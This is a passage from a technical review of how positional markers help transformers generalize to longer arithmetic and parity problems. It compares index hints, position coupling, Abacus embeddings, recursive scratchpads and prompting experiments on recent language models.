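| Learning rate for parity | 0.000001 | 0.001, falling to 0.000001 |
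| Training steps | 64,000, with 64 problems each | 10,000, with 256 packed inputs each |

Several of these differences favour the smaller models. A 50-bit test is only 1.25 times a training length of 40, whereas a 60-bit test is three times a training length of 20. Even the hinted models that succeeded after training on 30 bits had to generalize to only 1.7 times that length. The greater variety of problem lengths in training may also have helped. On a simple counting task, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found no generalization when every training sequence had the same length.

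Their models were also trained on more problems. Each packed input held 512 tokens, or about eight hinted parity problems at a training length of 40, for a total of roughly 20 million problems, compared with about 4 million in the other experiment. Their learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights, started 1,000 times higher. A very low rate is common in fine-tuning, where the weights are already useful, but it can leave a randomly initialized network undertrained. Ebrahimi and colleagues list no separate rate for training from scratch.

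Some independent evidence suggests that more training can make up for a lack of pretraining. On 60-digit addition, Nogueira and colleagues found that models trained from scratch also reached 100% accuracy, but needed about ten times as many examples as pretrained ones. With only 1,000 examples of 15-digit addition, the pretrained model scored 99.3% and the one trained from scratch scored zero. Pretraining helped almost as much in base 19, where the pretrained model scored 97.6%, so it can't have helped mainly by teaching particular sums. These tests didn't go beyond the training length, so they show only that models can learn to use markers from scratch, not that they will generalize to longer numbers.

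Depth is a less likely explanation for BLOOMZ's failure. *Position Coupling* (2024) reimplemented index hints for addition and found that one-layer models had almost zero accuracy even on their training data, while six-layer models learned the task. This fits the fact that an induction head needs at least two layers. BLOOMZ has far more than two, so it had enough layers to match markers.

Positional encoding might have contributed. ALiBi makes distant tokens harder to attend to, and a matching marker is always far away in the longest strings. Some attention heads could have learned to overcome this penalty during pretraining. But Zhou, Bradley and colleagues also got worse results on hinted parity with rotary encoding, so even their success depended partly on the encoding.

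It is also unclear how much the hints contributed to that success. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues compared their format with a scratchpad in which the model first wrote the number of ones modulo 10, and no run with that scratchpad generalized significantly to 50 bits. But the two scratchpads also required different computations, and the researchers didn't test the successful one without its hints.

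Neither group varied the differences in the table one at a time, so random words may have failed because of the low learning rate, the much longer test strings or the words' lack of order. Training the six-layer model on running parity with random words, at its original learning rate and training lengths, would show whether a model learning from scratch needs ordered symbols.

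## Must the markers be written as tokens?

Extra tokens alone don't help a model with longer problems. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' parity experiments, putting a # before every bit lengthened the text as much as random words did, but it didn't improve accuracy on long strings. In 2024, two groups ran the opposite test for addition by showing the model which digits belong together without adding tokens, and their models could add longer numbers than models with index hints had.

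### Shared position numbers

The two methods, position coupling and Abacus embeddings, both build on learned absolute encoding, in which the model adds a trained vector for each token's position number to the token's own vector. These numbers normally run 1, 2, 3 and so on through the text. *Position Coupling* instead gives the same number to all digits with the same place value, in both operands and in the answer. Each digit's vector then contains the information that an index hint would add.

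McLeish and colleagues introduced Abacus embeddings in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. They write every number in reverse and count the digits within each number, starting from the ones digit. Here is 653 + 49 = 702 in all three formats:

| Method | Text | Position numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Index hints | a0b6c5d3+a0b0c4d9=a0b7c0d2 | A different one for each token, or none |
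| Position coupling | 653+049=2070 | 6 7 8 9 6 7 8 9 8 7 6 5 |
| Abacus embeddings | 356+94=207 | 1 2 3 0 1 2 0 1 2 3 |

The sum takes 26 tokens with index hints, 12 with position coupling and 10 with Abacus embeddings, which do without padding zeros.

In the position coupling example, 8 marks the ones place, 7 the tens and 6 the hundreds. The starting number is arbitrary. Both methods choose it at random during training, as with index hints, so that every position vector is trained.

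Suppose the model has just written the 0 in the tens place, which has position number 7. It now needs the hundreds digit:

1. It looks for the operand digits numbered 6, one less than the current number, and finds 6 and 0. Their sum is 6.
2. It looks at the three digits numbered 7, which are 5, 4 and the 0 it has just written. Since 5 + 4 is 9 but the written digit is 0, there must be a carry.
3. It writes 6 + 1 = 7.

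The RASP-L program for hinted addition uses the same carry rule. The researchers found a similar split of the computation in a trained model with one layer and two attention heads. One head attended to the two digits to be added, and the other to the three digits that determine the carry.

### From 20 or 30 digits to 100 or more

After training on sums of up to 30 digits, models with position coupling got a median of more than 95% of 200-digit sums right across eight runs. The median reflects a typical run better than a best-of-ten score would. However, in the comparison of training lengths, the researchers chose the best version of each model by its performance on 200-digit sums, and choosing this way requires long problems with known answers.

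That comparison used one-layer models. Training on up to 10 digits was enough for 70-digit sums, although hinted models trained on up to 10 digits had not generalized at all. Training on up to 20 digits was enough for 135-digit sums. Models trained on up to 160 digits also did well on 500-digit sums, but those trained on up to 40 or 80 digits did not.

McLeish and colleagues trained on sums of up to 20 digits and reached up to 99% accuracy at 100 digits. Standard models with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% across many combinations of operand lengths beyond the training range, up to 100 digits each. Accuracy rose to 99.1% when the model also applied the same layers repeatedly and received the original input again at each layer. McLeish and colleagues averaged their results over three runs.

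Position coupling also worked for copying. One-layer models trained on strings of up to 40 digits copied and reversed strings of up to 300 almost perfectly. These strings contained many repeats because there are only ten digits. Six-layer models without shared position numbers failed as soon as the strings exceeded the training length.

These results depend on giving matching digits the same position number, not just on training all the position vectors. *Position Coupling* includes a comparison that gives every token its own position number and starts the numbering at a random point. This also trains the whole range of vectors, but the models did not generalize well on addition.

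### Index hints in the same comparison

The researchers also tested index hints, using their own code because the original was unavailable. Their six-layer models used either random-start position vectors or no positional encoding. Hints helped, but no hinted model generalized beyond 50 digits, and all failed completely from 70 digits on.

This is a fair test of hints with those two encodings. It doesn't include the FIRE recipe of Zhou, Alon and colleagues, but even that recipe had reached only 45 digits in its best runs with a training length of 30. The new results are therefore roughly in line with the earlier ones, and position coupling does much better than both at this training length.

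Some of the advantage probably comes from the shorter text. Written hints put more tokens between a digit and its match, and the model has to process more positions than it saw in training. The comparison can't separate this effect from the difficulty of matching hints and reading the digits beside them.

### Why one layer is enough

One-layer models with position coupling generalized to 200 digits, whereas one-layer models with index hints failed even on their training problems.

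A written hint and its digit are separate tokens. As in an induction head, the model therefore needs one layer to link them and another to match the hint and read the digit.

A shared position number is part of the digit's vector from the start, so one attention head can match the number and read the digit in a single step, much as it can with Li and McClelland's random labels.

*Position Coupling* proves that hints can't help one-layer models without positional encoding. Such a model gives the same output for any two prompts that contain the same tokens in a different order and end with the same token. For example, it can't correctly answer both a4b2+a3b9= (81) and a2b4+a3b9= (63). It could solve at most 6.2% of three-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums. The proof doesn't cover models with position vectors, for which the only evidence is that training failed.

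With shared numbers, a one-layer model with two heads can in principle add numbers of up to

2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits,

where d, the length of each token's vector, is at least 21. A vector of 33 entries is already enough for 254 digits. The researchers proved this by constructing suitable weights, which doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

More layers didn't help in practice. Models with one to five layers performed similarly, and six-layer models did slightly worse. The researchers suspect that deeper models more easily learn shortcuts that work only within the training range.

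### Adding many numbers

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, extended position coupling to sums of many numbers. Shared place values are not enough for these sums, because the model must read the ones digit of every operand to write the ones digit of the answer directly, so the number of lookups grows with the number of operands.

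They therefore added a scratchpad of running totals. For 57 + 48 + 96 = 201, the full text is:

057+048+096=000>750>501>102

The totals are in reversed format and stand for 0, 57, 105 and 201. At each step, the model adds one operand to the latest total, so it needs only two numbers at a time. Each token has two position numbers, one for the digit's place value and one for the operand or total it belongs to. For instance, 048 and 750 share the second position number because the model adds them.

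The group trained models on up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits and tested them on up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. Over six runs, models with two layers and two heads solved a median of at least 90% of problems for every combination of sizes. A correct answer to the largest problems requires 1,023 correct tokens in a row.

Neither the scratchpad nor position coupling worked nearly as well alone. With position coupling alone, accuracy outside the training range was close to zero. Models that used the scratchpad with FIRE or no positional encoding, instead of position coupling, barely solved problems with 13 numbers of 12 digits.

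Cho and colleagues found the same pattern on running parity, where each bit had the same position number as its parity. These models were nearly perfect on strings of up to 100 bits. With the same scratchpad but no shared numbers, models using FIRE or no position encoding worked up to about 35 bits. In this test, the shared numbers served the same purpose as the random words that Ebrahimi and colleagues had written beside each bit and its parity.

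For multiplication, the group used three position numbers per token. After training on numbers of up to 10 digits, the models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 digits with at least 78.55% accuracy.

### Tags that distinguish digits without matching them

Marking each token as unique without linking it to its match gives a much smaller gain. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) tagged each token by filling part of its vector with random numbers. They drew new numbers for every pass through the training data and for testing. A tag helps the model tell one 7 from another, but the tags in the answer don't match those in the problem.

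The models were the size of a small GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and learned from sums of up to 10 digits with written steps. With ordinary position vectors, they failed on longer sums. Replacing those vectors with random tags extended addition to about 12 digits. The tags also helped with reversing numbers with many repeated digits, which had been difficult for models trained from scratch without position vectors.

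Random tags resemble the non-aligned markers that failed in the parity experiments, so a modest gain is plausible. But the experiment used only 120,000 training examples, compared with 20 million for Abacus embeddings, and the difference in results can't be due to matching alone.

### Rewriting the problem at each step

The model can also avoid looking far back by rewriting the rest of the problem after each step. Shen and colleagues tried this with a format they called a recursive scratchpad. For 239 + 821, the model adds the ones digits, then writes the remaining digits in reverse as 32 + 28. The next two digits to add are then the first digit of each number.

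Models trained on up to 10 digits got 96% of 12-digit sums and 55% of 13-digit sums right with this format. With a scratchpad that listed the steps without repeating the remaining digits, accuracy was zero at 11 digits. The recursive scratchpad helped only pretrained models.

Hou and colleagues developed the idea into a general method called Turing Programs, named after the Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and changes one cell of a tape at a time. As in their scratchpad for 100-digit addition, each step is a copy of the previous one with a few small changes, so the model mostly has to copy text.

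The model can find its place by matching runs of tokens, as in ordinary copying, so it needs no separate marker. The group proved that a RASP program of this kind can simulate a Turing machine without arithmetic on positions. If the program matches runs of n tokens, its length is proportional to n and it works for a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. The proof assumes that no run of n tokens repeats and that the machine stays within the space of its input.

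Besides addition, the method worked for multiplication by one-digit and three-digit numbers. In both cases, models trained on numbers of up to 50 digits were about 97% accurate at 100 digits. Models also learned to imitate randomly generated Turing machines, predicting the next step almost perfectly on tapes two to three times the training length. That test covered only single steps, and even rare errors would accumulate over a long computation.

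Turing Programs show that a model doesn't need a matching symbol for every digit, but they require far more text than index hints. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the scratchpads can be long and cumbersome, and that some of their results on longer problems were not robust.

### Can a model learn which tokens match?

In both position coupling and index hints, a person decides in advance which tokens belong together. *Position as Probability* describes a method meant to avoid this. At each token, the model keeps a probability for every position it might need and updates these probabilities with a learned rule. When addition is written out in steps, each step takes five tokens, so the model has to learn to move to the next pair of digits after every fifth token. The method can handle strings with repeated tokens, such as "aaaa".

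*Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) examines the underlying lookups in simpler tasks. It kept the input length fixed and changed only how far back the model had to copy from. In training, the models copied ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens. They were less accurate at other delays, so unfamiliar distances can cause errors even when all the positions are familiar. Models with rotary encoding generalized worst, and those with no positional encoding generalized best.

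Rotary encoding does well when the token a model needs is always the same distance back. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), models had to output the token three places back at every position. After training on sequences of up to 16 tokens, models with rotary encoding were still perfect at 48 tokens, while accuracy with learned absolute vectors fell to 37%. The models with absolute vectors still worked at the trained positions, which make up a third of a 48-token sequence, but their accuracy dropped to chance beyond them.

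Lookup by content can work on much longer inputs than lookup by a varying position. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) compares two similar retrieval tasks, one solved by matching symbols and the other by position. Models stayed above 90% accuracy on the first up to a length of 850, 53 times the training length, but barely generalized on the second. These results are consistent with how both written markers and shared numbers work, although none of the three studies tested either method.

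### What written markers cost

The most direct drawback of writing the markers as tokens is that they lengthen the text. *Position Coupling* estimates that doubling the text with index hints can require up to four times as much training time and memory, because attention compares pairs of tokens. The answer also doubles in length, and McLeish and colleagues note that this doubles the computation needed to produce it. Shared position numbers add no tokens to the text.

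The model must also write the correct markers, which gives it more chances to make mistakes. This effect may be small, since BLOOMZ did almost equally well on running parity whether it wrote the markers itself or the researchers inserted them.

A finite set of symbols limits the length of the problems, and so do shared position numbers. The model needs a trained vector for every position number, and researchers have to fix the highest number before training. With Abacus embeddings, for example, starting points of up to 100 and training sums of up to 20 digits cover position numbers up to about 120. The longest operands that McLeish and colleagues report their models adding successfully also have 120 digits.

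Both approaches depend on knowing the structure of the task. In an addition problem, digits with the same place value belong together, but most ordinary text has no comparable rule. Cho and colleagues say that even for known structures, their choice of scratchpad and position numbers relied heavily on intuition. Turing Programs are more general, but someone still has to supply an algorithm and write its steps as training examples.

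When the model is used, it needs the same position information it had in training. With index hints, a person or program has to label each new problem first, and with shared numbers, software has to assign the positions. Assigning positions is easier with Abacus embeddings, because the software only has to find each number and count its digits. McLeish and colleagues showed that Abacus embeddings can be combined with FIRE or rotary encoding, but they didn't test the combination on ordinary language.

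Written markers do have the practical advantage of requiring no change to the network. Anyone can type them into a prompt for an existing language model, whereas shared position numbers require access to the model's positional encoding and training with the new numbering.

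## Do markers help large pretrained language models?

Markers have helped large pretrained models in several prompting experiments, most of which also used written-out steps. Fine-tuning such models to use a new number format has had mixed results. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Direct answers from recent models

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested six models on long addition, one of them both with and without code execution. They prompted each model to add two numbers and write only the answer. Both numbers had the same length, from 1 to 100 digits, and each model got 100 random problems per length.

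Every model without code execution fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew. Most already had a noticeable error rate at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did much better because it usually calculated the sum with a short Python script. It still made mistakes when it skipped the tool or miscopied the result.

The researchers found two common kinds of mistake. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. The sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but if the second number shifts one place to the right, the result is 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum with a shift of up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

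In a close carry error, the first wrong digit is off by one because the model carried from a column that totals 9 or failed to carry from one that totals 10. For example, 11 + 19 = 20 is a close carry error. These two kinds covered more than half of every model's mistakes:

| Model | Misalignment and close carry errors, as a share of all mistakes | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
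| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Across all the models, 8,081 answers had only a misalignment error, 9,347 had only a close carry error and 543 fitted both descriptions. Some of the remaining mistakes were runaway answers, at least 50% longer than the correct sum.

Matching markers ought to prevent misalignment, which accounted for most of the errors of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, which markers don't address. Bie and colleagues didn't test markers, so we can only guess how much markers would help these models.

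Tokenization seems to contribute to misalignment, but the study doesn't estimate what share of the errors it causes. GPT-5 reads a number from the left in groups of three digits, with one or two left over at the end if the length isn't a multiple of three. Its accuracy was significantly higher when there were none left over. Misalignment errors in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell with a period of three digits, and their most common shift was three places, the length of a full token. The Gemini and Gemma models, which read one digit per token, had no such pattern and typically shifted by one place.

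However, using one digit per token does not solve the problem, because models that tokenize numbers this way tended to make more misalignment errors overall. Bie and colleagues report that Singh and Strouse found in 2024 that GPT-4 is more accurate when separators make it group digits from the right. These separators resemble very sparse markers, but they are all identical and work by changing how numbers are split into tokens.

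Errors on close carries appeared largely independent of each other. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it solves a problem containing n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About one column in five is a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. With an error rate of 5% per close carry, the model would get only 46% of these sums right.

About half of all close carries come from digits that add up to 9, where the total depends on a carry from further right. In the other half, such as 8 plus a carry or 10 without one, the two digits alone determine whether to carry.

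*Number Cookbook* (2024), an older benchmark, tested position-based lookup more directly by asking models for the digit at a given position in a long number, without intermediate steps or tools. On the longest numbers, GPT-4o was right only 20% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Its accuracy on integer addition fell from nearly 100% in the shortest of four length ranges to 15% in the longest. The digit task requires no arithmetic, so carry errors can't explain GPT-4o's low score on it.

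### Addition with written reasoning

Bie and colleagues don't say how much hidden reasoning their models could do before answering. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with reasoning switched on, and accuracy still fell on long sums.

The researchers fitted the decline with a formula in which c is the number of digits:

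accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

They assume that attention picks up a little noise from irrelevant tokens and that this noise accumulates over a long problem. The model makes a mistake once the accumulated error crosses a threshold. Here r measures the noise, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one. Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version, and their ratio is the probability that the error stays below the threshold.

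In a second experiment, the prompt set out a procedure for addition. For 123 and 4567, it had the model produce:

1. the digits of each number in reverse, 3 2 1 and 7 6 5 4
2. the pairs (3,7), (2,6), (1,5) and (0,4)
3. the pair sums 10, 8, 6 and 4
4. the digits after carrying, 0 9 6 4, and finally 4690

From the fitted values of r and q, one can calculate approximate accuracies for 20-digit sums:

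| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 50% | 45% |
| Listed procedure | 79% | 95% |

Once the model has written the pairs, the digits it needs are side by side, as the bits and parities were in the interleaved scratchpad. But the procedure also separates adding from carrying and leaves the model less freedom to choose a method. These differences may explain part of the gain.

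The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on plain addition at all, but it did fit the results when the model followed the listed procedure. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for different lengths when it isn't given a procedure.

### Labelled digits in multiplication

The same study includes the closest test of index hints on a recent reasoning model. Its basic multiplication prompt had the model multiply the longer number by each digit of the shorter one and then add the results. The alternative prompt treated each number as a polynomial and gave every digit a label for its place. For 34 × 25, the model writes:

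- P0 = 4 and P1 = 3 for the first number, and Q0 = 5 and Q1 = 2 for the second
- R0 = 20, R1 = 23 and R2 = 6, where R1, for example, is P0 × Q1 + P1 × Q0
- S0 = 0, S1 = 5 and S2 = 8 after carrying, which gives 850

The labels show which digits to multiply, because the two digits' place numbers must add up to the place number of the result. Index hints let the model match identical symbols, but here it also has to add the numbers in the labels.

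The task was to multiply 7869 by numbers of different lengths. With a 10-digit number, the fitted curves imply that Flash is about 32% accurate with the basic prompt and 97% accurate with the labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model, reaches about 72% with the basic prompt.

Raju and Netrapalli attribute the gain to the place labels, which they expected to focus attention on the right tokens. But the new prompt also breaks the calculation into single-digit products and twice tells the model to check its work carefully. Measuring the effect of the labels would require a prompt with the same steps and warnings but no labels. They tried the new prompt only with Flash.

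### Markers in few-shot prompts

The earlier experiments by Bueno and colleagues separate markers from explanations more clearly. They prompted text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model from OpenAI, with a few worked examples and did no further training.

Their main task came from SCAN, a dataset of navigation commands that a model has to translate into sequences of actions. "Jump twice and walk twice" becomes JUMP JUMP WALK WALK. The prompt contained nine examples with outputs of up to 22 actions, and the test outputs had 24 to 48. In the version with markers, the model numbered each repetition and put a separator after each group:

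JUMP 1 JUMP 2 || WALK 1 WALK 2

Some prompts also included an explanation in ordinary language of how to work out the answer. A program removed the markers from the output before scoring. On 400 test problems, accuracy was as follows:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Explanations only | 2.5% |
| Markers only | 22.5% |
| Markers, with the explanation after the answer | 30.0% |
| Markers, with the explanation before the answer | 95.2% |

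Markers raised accuracy from 2.5% to 95.2% when the model also explained its steps first. Without them, it could write a correct explanation and then get stuck repeating actions. It could evidently determine how many actions to write but failed to track how many it had already written.

According to the researchers, the markers record progress, act as anchors for the start of a familiar pattern, and signal when to stop. In SCAN, the numbers mostly help with recording progress and signaling when to stop. After JUMP 2, for instance, the model can determine that "jump twice" is finished without counting the earlier tokens.

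A different method reached 99.7% on SCAN without markers. It split the command into smaller questions and let the model write repetitions in a short form such as 3*["LEFT"], which a Python script then expanded. Because the model never had to write out a long run of identical actions, it also avoided the counting problem.

For addition, Bueno and colleagues labelled each digit with a letter and gave the model five examples with numbers of up to five digits. With both explanations and markers, the model got an average of 73% right on problems with 4 to 14 digits, and about 60% at the longest lengths. These figures don't show how much the markers contributed on their own.

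Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried their random-word markers without fine-tuning. They gave Llama2-7B a one-sentence instruction and 33 examples of running parity, three for each length from 10 to 20 bits. They plotted accuracy with and without markers and noted similar results for two other models of about the same size. They listed no percentages and drew no separate conclusion, so their firm evidence for markers comes from the fine-tuned models.

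### Copying the remaining digits

A prompt can also remove the need to look up positions without adding markers. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) wrote prompts that spell out every step of an algorithm in detail, including how to calculate each carry. They called this algorithmic prompting and tested it on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code.

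The prompt contained three addition examples with answers of up to five digits. Accuracy was 90.5% on problems with 19-digit answers, compared with 9.5% when the examples showed only questions and answers. Accuracy on the parity of 20-bit lists was 95%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers attributed the gain mainly to the detailed prompt's lack of ambiguity. A short example might show that 2 + 6 produces no carry and 8 + 7 produces one, but many rules would fit those two cases. The detailed prompt states the rule and applies it at every step.

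Ebrahimi and colleagues later suggested another interpretation, that the prompt helps the model look up digits by position, which they call indexing. At each step, the prompt has the model copy the remaining digits and take the last one, so the model never has to find, say, the seventh digit from the right in the original number. The recursive scratchpads and Turing Programs described earlier rely on the same idea.

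The original study contains evidence for this interpretation. Zhou, Nova and colleagues designed the prompt to avoid indexing, which they considered an uncommon operation for a language model. When they changed the prompt so that the model had to find a digit at a different position each time, accuracy fell significantly. Most of the mistakes with the full prompt came in the early steps, when the model still had many digits to copy.

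Indexing can't be the whole explanation, though, because accuracy also fell when the prompt didn't show how to calculate the carry. When the researchers put a wrong digit into every calculation in the examples, accuracy dropped to nearly zero. The model was evidently following the written procedure, including its arithmetic, and not just using the layout to find digits for a method it already knew.

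### Numbered words

Researchers have also used markers in ordinary text, mainly to control its length. In *PositionID*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) had models number each word as they wrote it, as in "The 1 sun 2 is 3 shining 4 brightly 5". A model that has to write exactly 50 words can then read its progress from the last number.

The prompts asked for a certain number of words, sentences or paragraphs. The table shows the average difference between the requested and the actual length:

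| Prompting method | Words | Sentences | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 8.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Thinking about length first | 17.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Second attempt after learning the error | 5.3 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Numbered units | 4.8 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

Numbering worked best overall, but only slightly better than telling the model how far off its first attempt was. It also helped only with the units being numbered. When the model numbered sentences, its average error in word count was 16.6, about twice the error without numbering. Numbering words also increased the error in sentence count.

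Wang and colleagues tested whether a model could learn this ability and then work without visible numbers. They fine-tuned Yi-6B-Chat, a six-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of numbered and ordinary responses. In tests without numbers, its average error in words fell from 58.2 to 53.8, compared with 57.9 after training only on ordinary responses. The improvement was small and limited to words and sentences, while the error in paragraphs rose from 5.9 to 6.8.

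In a separate copying task, software numbered the words in the text so that the model could specify the first and last word of a passage. A tool then copied the passage. The success rate was 80.8% with the numbers and 68.1% when the model had to specify the positions without seeing them. This is close to a direct test of position-based lookup, because the model only had to locate the passage.

In later methods, either the model or external software does the counting. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) has the model write a countdown, with one number before each word and a zero at the end. The most recent number shows how many words remain, so the model doesn't have to compare its progress with the target. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) leaves the counting to external software because language models make many counting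 errors. The software inserts notes such as "[20 words]" as the model writes.

### New number formats in fine-tuning

In *NumeroLogic*, Schwartz, Choshen and colleagues (2024) put the number of digits before each number, so that 42 becomes 2:42. Without this prefix, a model reading from left to right can't tell whether an initial 4 means forty or four million until it reaches the end of the number. The prefix doesn't label the individual digits, so the model still has to keep track of their places.

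The group fine-tuned Llama2-7B separately on each of several tasks. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Plain numbers | With digit counts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 5-digit integers | 99.86 | 100.0 |
| Multiplying 3-digit integers | 34.20 | 35.33 |
| Adding 5-digit decimals | 91.40 | 94.43 |
| Multiplying 3-digit decimals | 24.73 | 31.03 |

The gains were larger for decimals, where the prefix gives separate counts for the digits before and after the decimal point. Extra tokens alone didn't help, as with the constant markers in the parity experiments. In decimal multiplication, replacing the extra symbols with the same number of spaces gave 24.37%, no better than plain numbers.

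A much smaller model, trained from scratch on several tasks at once, reached 88.37% accuracy on 3-digit addition with plain numbers. Accuracy rose to 89.34% with digit-count prefixes only in the answer, and to 98.05% with them only in the problem. The prefix thus helped mainly with reading numbers, not with planning the length of the answer.

Schwartz and colleagues also continued Llama2-7B's training on ordinary web text with digit counts added. This raised its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by 0.5%, while the same training with plain numbers didn't help. The gain was 1.16% on tasks containing numbers and 0.14% on the others. The arithmetic tests used no numbers longer than those in training, so they don't show whether digit counts improve length generalization.

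*Number Cookbook* reports two negative results. The first is that index hints didn't work for models trained from scratch on a single task. In some of the paper's other experiments, such models trained on numbers of only one to eight digits. If the models with hints did too, their failure would match Zhou, Alon and colleagues' finding that hinted models failed at a training length of 10 digits.

The second negative result comes from fine-tuning the pretrained model Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning on ordinary numbers improved its performance on many numerical tasks, though not on those that require identifying particular digits. Changing the number format, tokenizer or positional encoding during fine-tuning disrupted what the model had already learned and substantially reduced its performance. The low scores of the hinted Qwen2.5-7B model in *The Imitation Game*, even on lengths it had trained on,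 may partly have the same cause.

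## Do the gains show that position lookup was missing and the procedure was not?

The gains show that finding the right items was one obstacle for these models. They don't show that a model trained without markers had already learned a working procedure. For some tasks, the procedure was an obstacle too.

The argument for the stronger conclusion has three premises:

1. Models trained without markers fail on longer problems.
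2. Models trained with markers succeed on them.
3. Markers change how a model finds the items it needs, but not what it has to do with them.

If all three are true, the failures must come from finding the items. Ebrahimi and colleagues reason this way about running parity. They proposed their random words to expose the cause of the failure, not as a practical fix. Zhou, Alon and colleagues explain the effect of hints on addition similarly. The RASP-L conjecture is more neutral, because it concerns the length of the whole program, including the lookups and the carry.

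The experiments on addition and running parity support the first two premises, although success with markers also depended on the training length, the positional encoding and the random seed. The third premise is harder to establish.

### Tasks that need no position lookup

If position lookup is the main obstacle, models should generalize without markers on tasks that don't require it. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained models on several tasks that allow this comparison:

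| Task | Position lookup needed? | Result on longer problems, without markers |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one given number to another | No | Near-perfect at twice the training length |
| Name the most frequent symbol in a string | No | Perfect with at least 10 extra symbols |
| Copy a string made of two symbols | Yes | Failed |
| Give the parity of a string, without a scratchpad | No | Failed |

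The first three results fit the lookup explanation. On the most-frequent-symbol task, models trained on strings of up to 10 symbols still reached a median accuracy of 50% on strings of 60.

Parity without a scratchpad doesn't fit this explanation, because the missing part is the procedure. The answer depends only on how many ones the string contains, so the model never has to find a particular bit. Yet these models couldn't learn even the training problems. A transformer has to process all the bits in a fixed number of layers. The answer is a single symbol, so there are no matching items for markers to connect.

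The inference can therefore apply only to tasks whose individual steps are easy once the model has the right items, such as running parity and reversed addition.

### Errors from neighbouring digits

A model that adds correctly but looks in the wrong place should give correct sums of the wrong digits. In 42 + 39, for example, it might add 4 and 9 instead of 2 and 9, and write 3 in the ones place.

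Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained models without hints on sums of up to 10 digits, and these models often made this mistake on 11-digit sums. This is the most direct behavioural evidence that lookup failed while summing still worked.

The researchers did not report how often it happened, and a single wrong digit can fit this description by chance. If the model may be off by one place in either number or both, there are eight wrong pairs it could have added. Each pair has about a 10% chance of producing a particular wrong digit, so at least one of the eight would match a random wrong digit about 57% of the time. A run of wrong digits that all fit the same shift would be much stronger evidence, because four in a row would fit a given shift by chance once in 10,000 cases.

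The group also tried to remove the problem by writing matching digits side by side, starting with the ones. In this format, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes 29, 43 = 18. It didn't improve length generalization, and the errors moved to adjacent places in the answer.

Pairing the digits saves the model from matching the two numbers to each other, but it still has to match each answer digit to its pair, which makes this result less surprising. If every character is one token, the first answer digit comes 3n tokens after the start of its pair in a problem with n pairs. That distance is 30 tokens for 10 pairs and 33 for 11, so the longer problem again requires a lookup over an unfamiliar distance. The interleaved parity format did generalize, but it also put the answer symbols next to the bits.

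If the models added the right pair and then wrote the result one place too early or too late, the paired format is good evidence that summing was intact. The brief description of the errors is consistent with that kind of misplacement but doesn't establish it.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues concluded that misalignment shows transformers are inherently limited in how precisely they can identify positions. The experiment can't establish that, since it tested particular encodings and training data. In the same paper, they also conclude that nothing inherent in the design of transformers prevents length generalization. The two statements are compatible only if a suitable format and encoding can overcome the limitation.

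### Errors with and without a carry

Carries provide another way to separate errors in finding the right digits from errors in adding them. If the models had trouble with the procedure, we would expect more errors where there is a carry.

Zhou, Alon and colleagues found that errors were almost equally common with and without a carry. About half the places in long random sums receive a carry, so if the comparison counts individual places, similar numbers of errors mean roughly equal error rates.

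However, the group's standard format included both hints and reversed numbers, and they did not specify which models this comparison covers. The comparison therefore can't show what went wrong in models without hints. It suggests only that carries were not a particular weakness in the group's experiments on random sums.

The location of the remaining errors is more informative about lookup. Averaged over ten runs, the hinted models with FIRE encoding made errors about equally often at every place in 100-digit sums. If they had learned to find only the first 40 digits, their errors would cluster beyond the 40th place. Some individual models did make more errors at particular places, so the even spread does not hold for every model.

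### Markers also help with counting and stopping

Markers connect an answer digit to the digits it depends on. In the RASP-L program for hinted addition, they also show which place comes next and when the answer is complete, so the gains could come partly from better stopping.

Stopping can be the whole problem. Cheng trained models to find the most frequent symbol in a string and compared two forms of the answer. In one, the model wrote the symbol once. In the other, it repeated the symbol until the answer was as long as the input. The percentages show exact match on strings longer than those in training:

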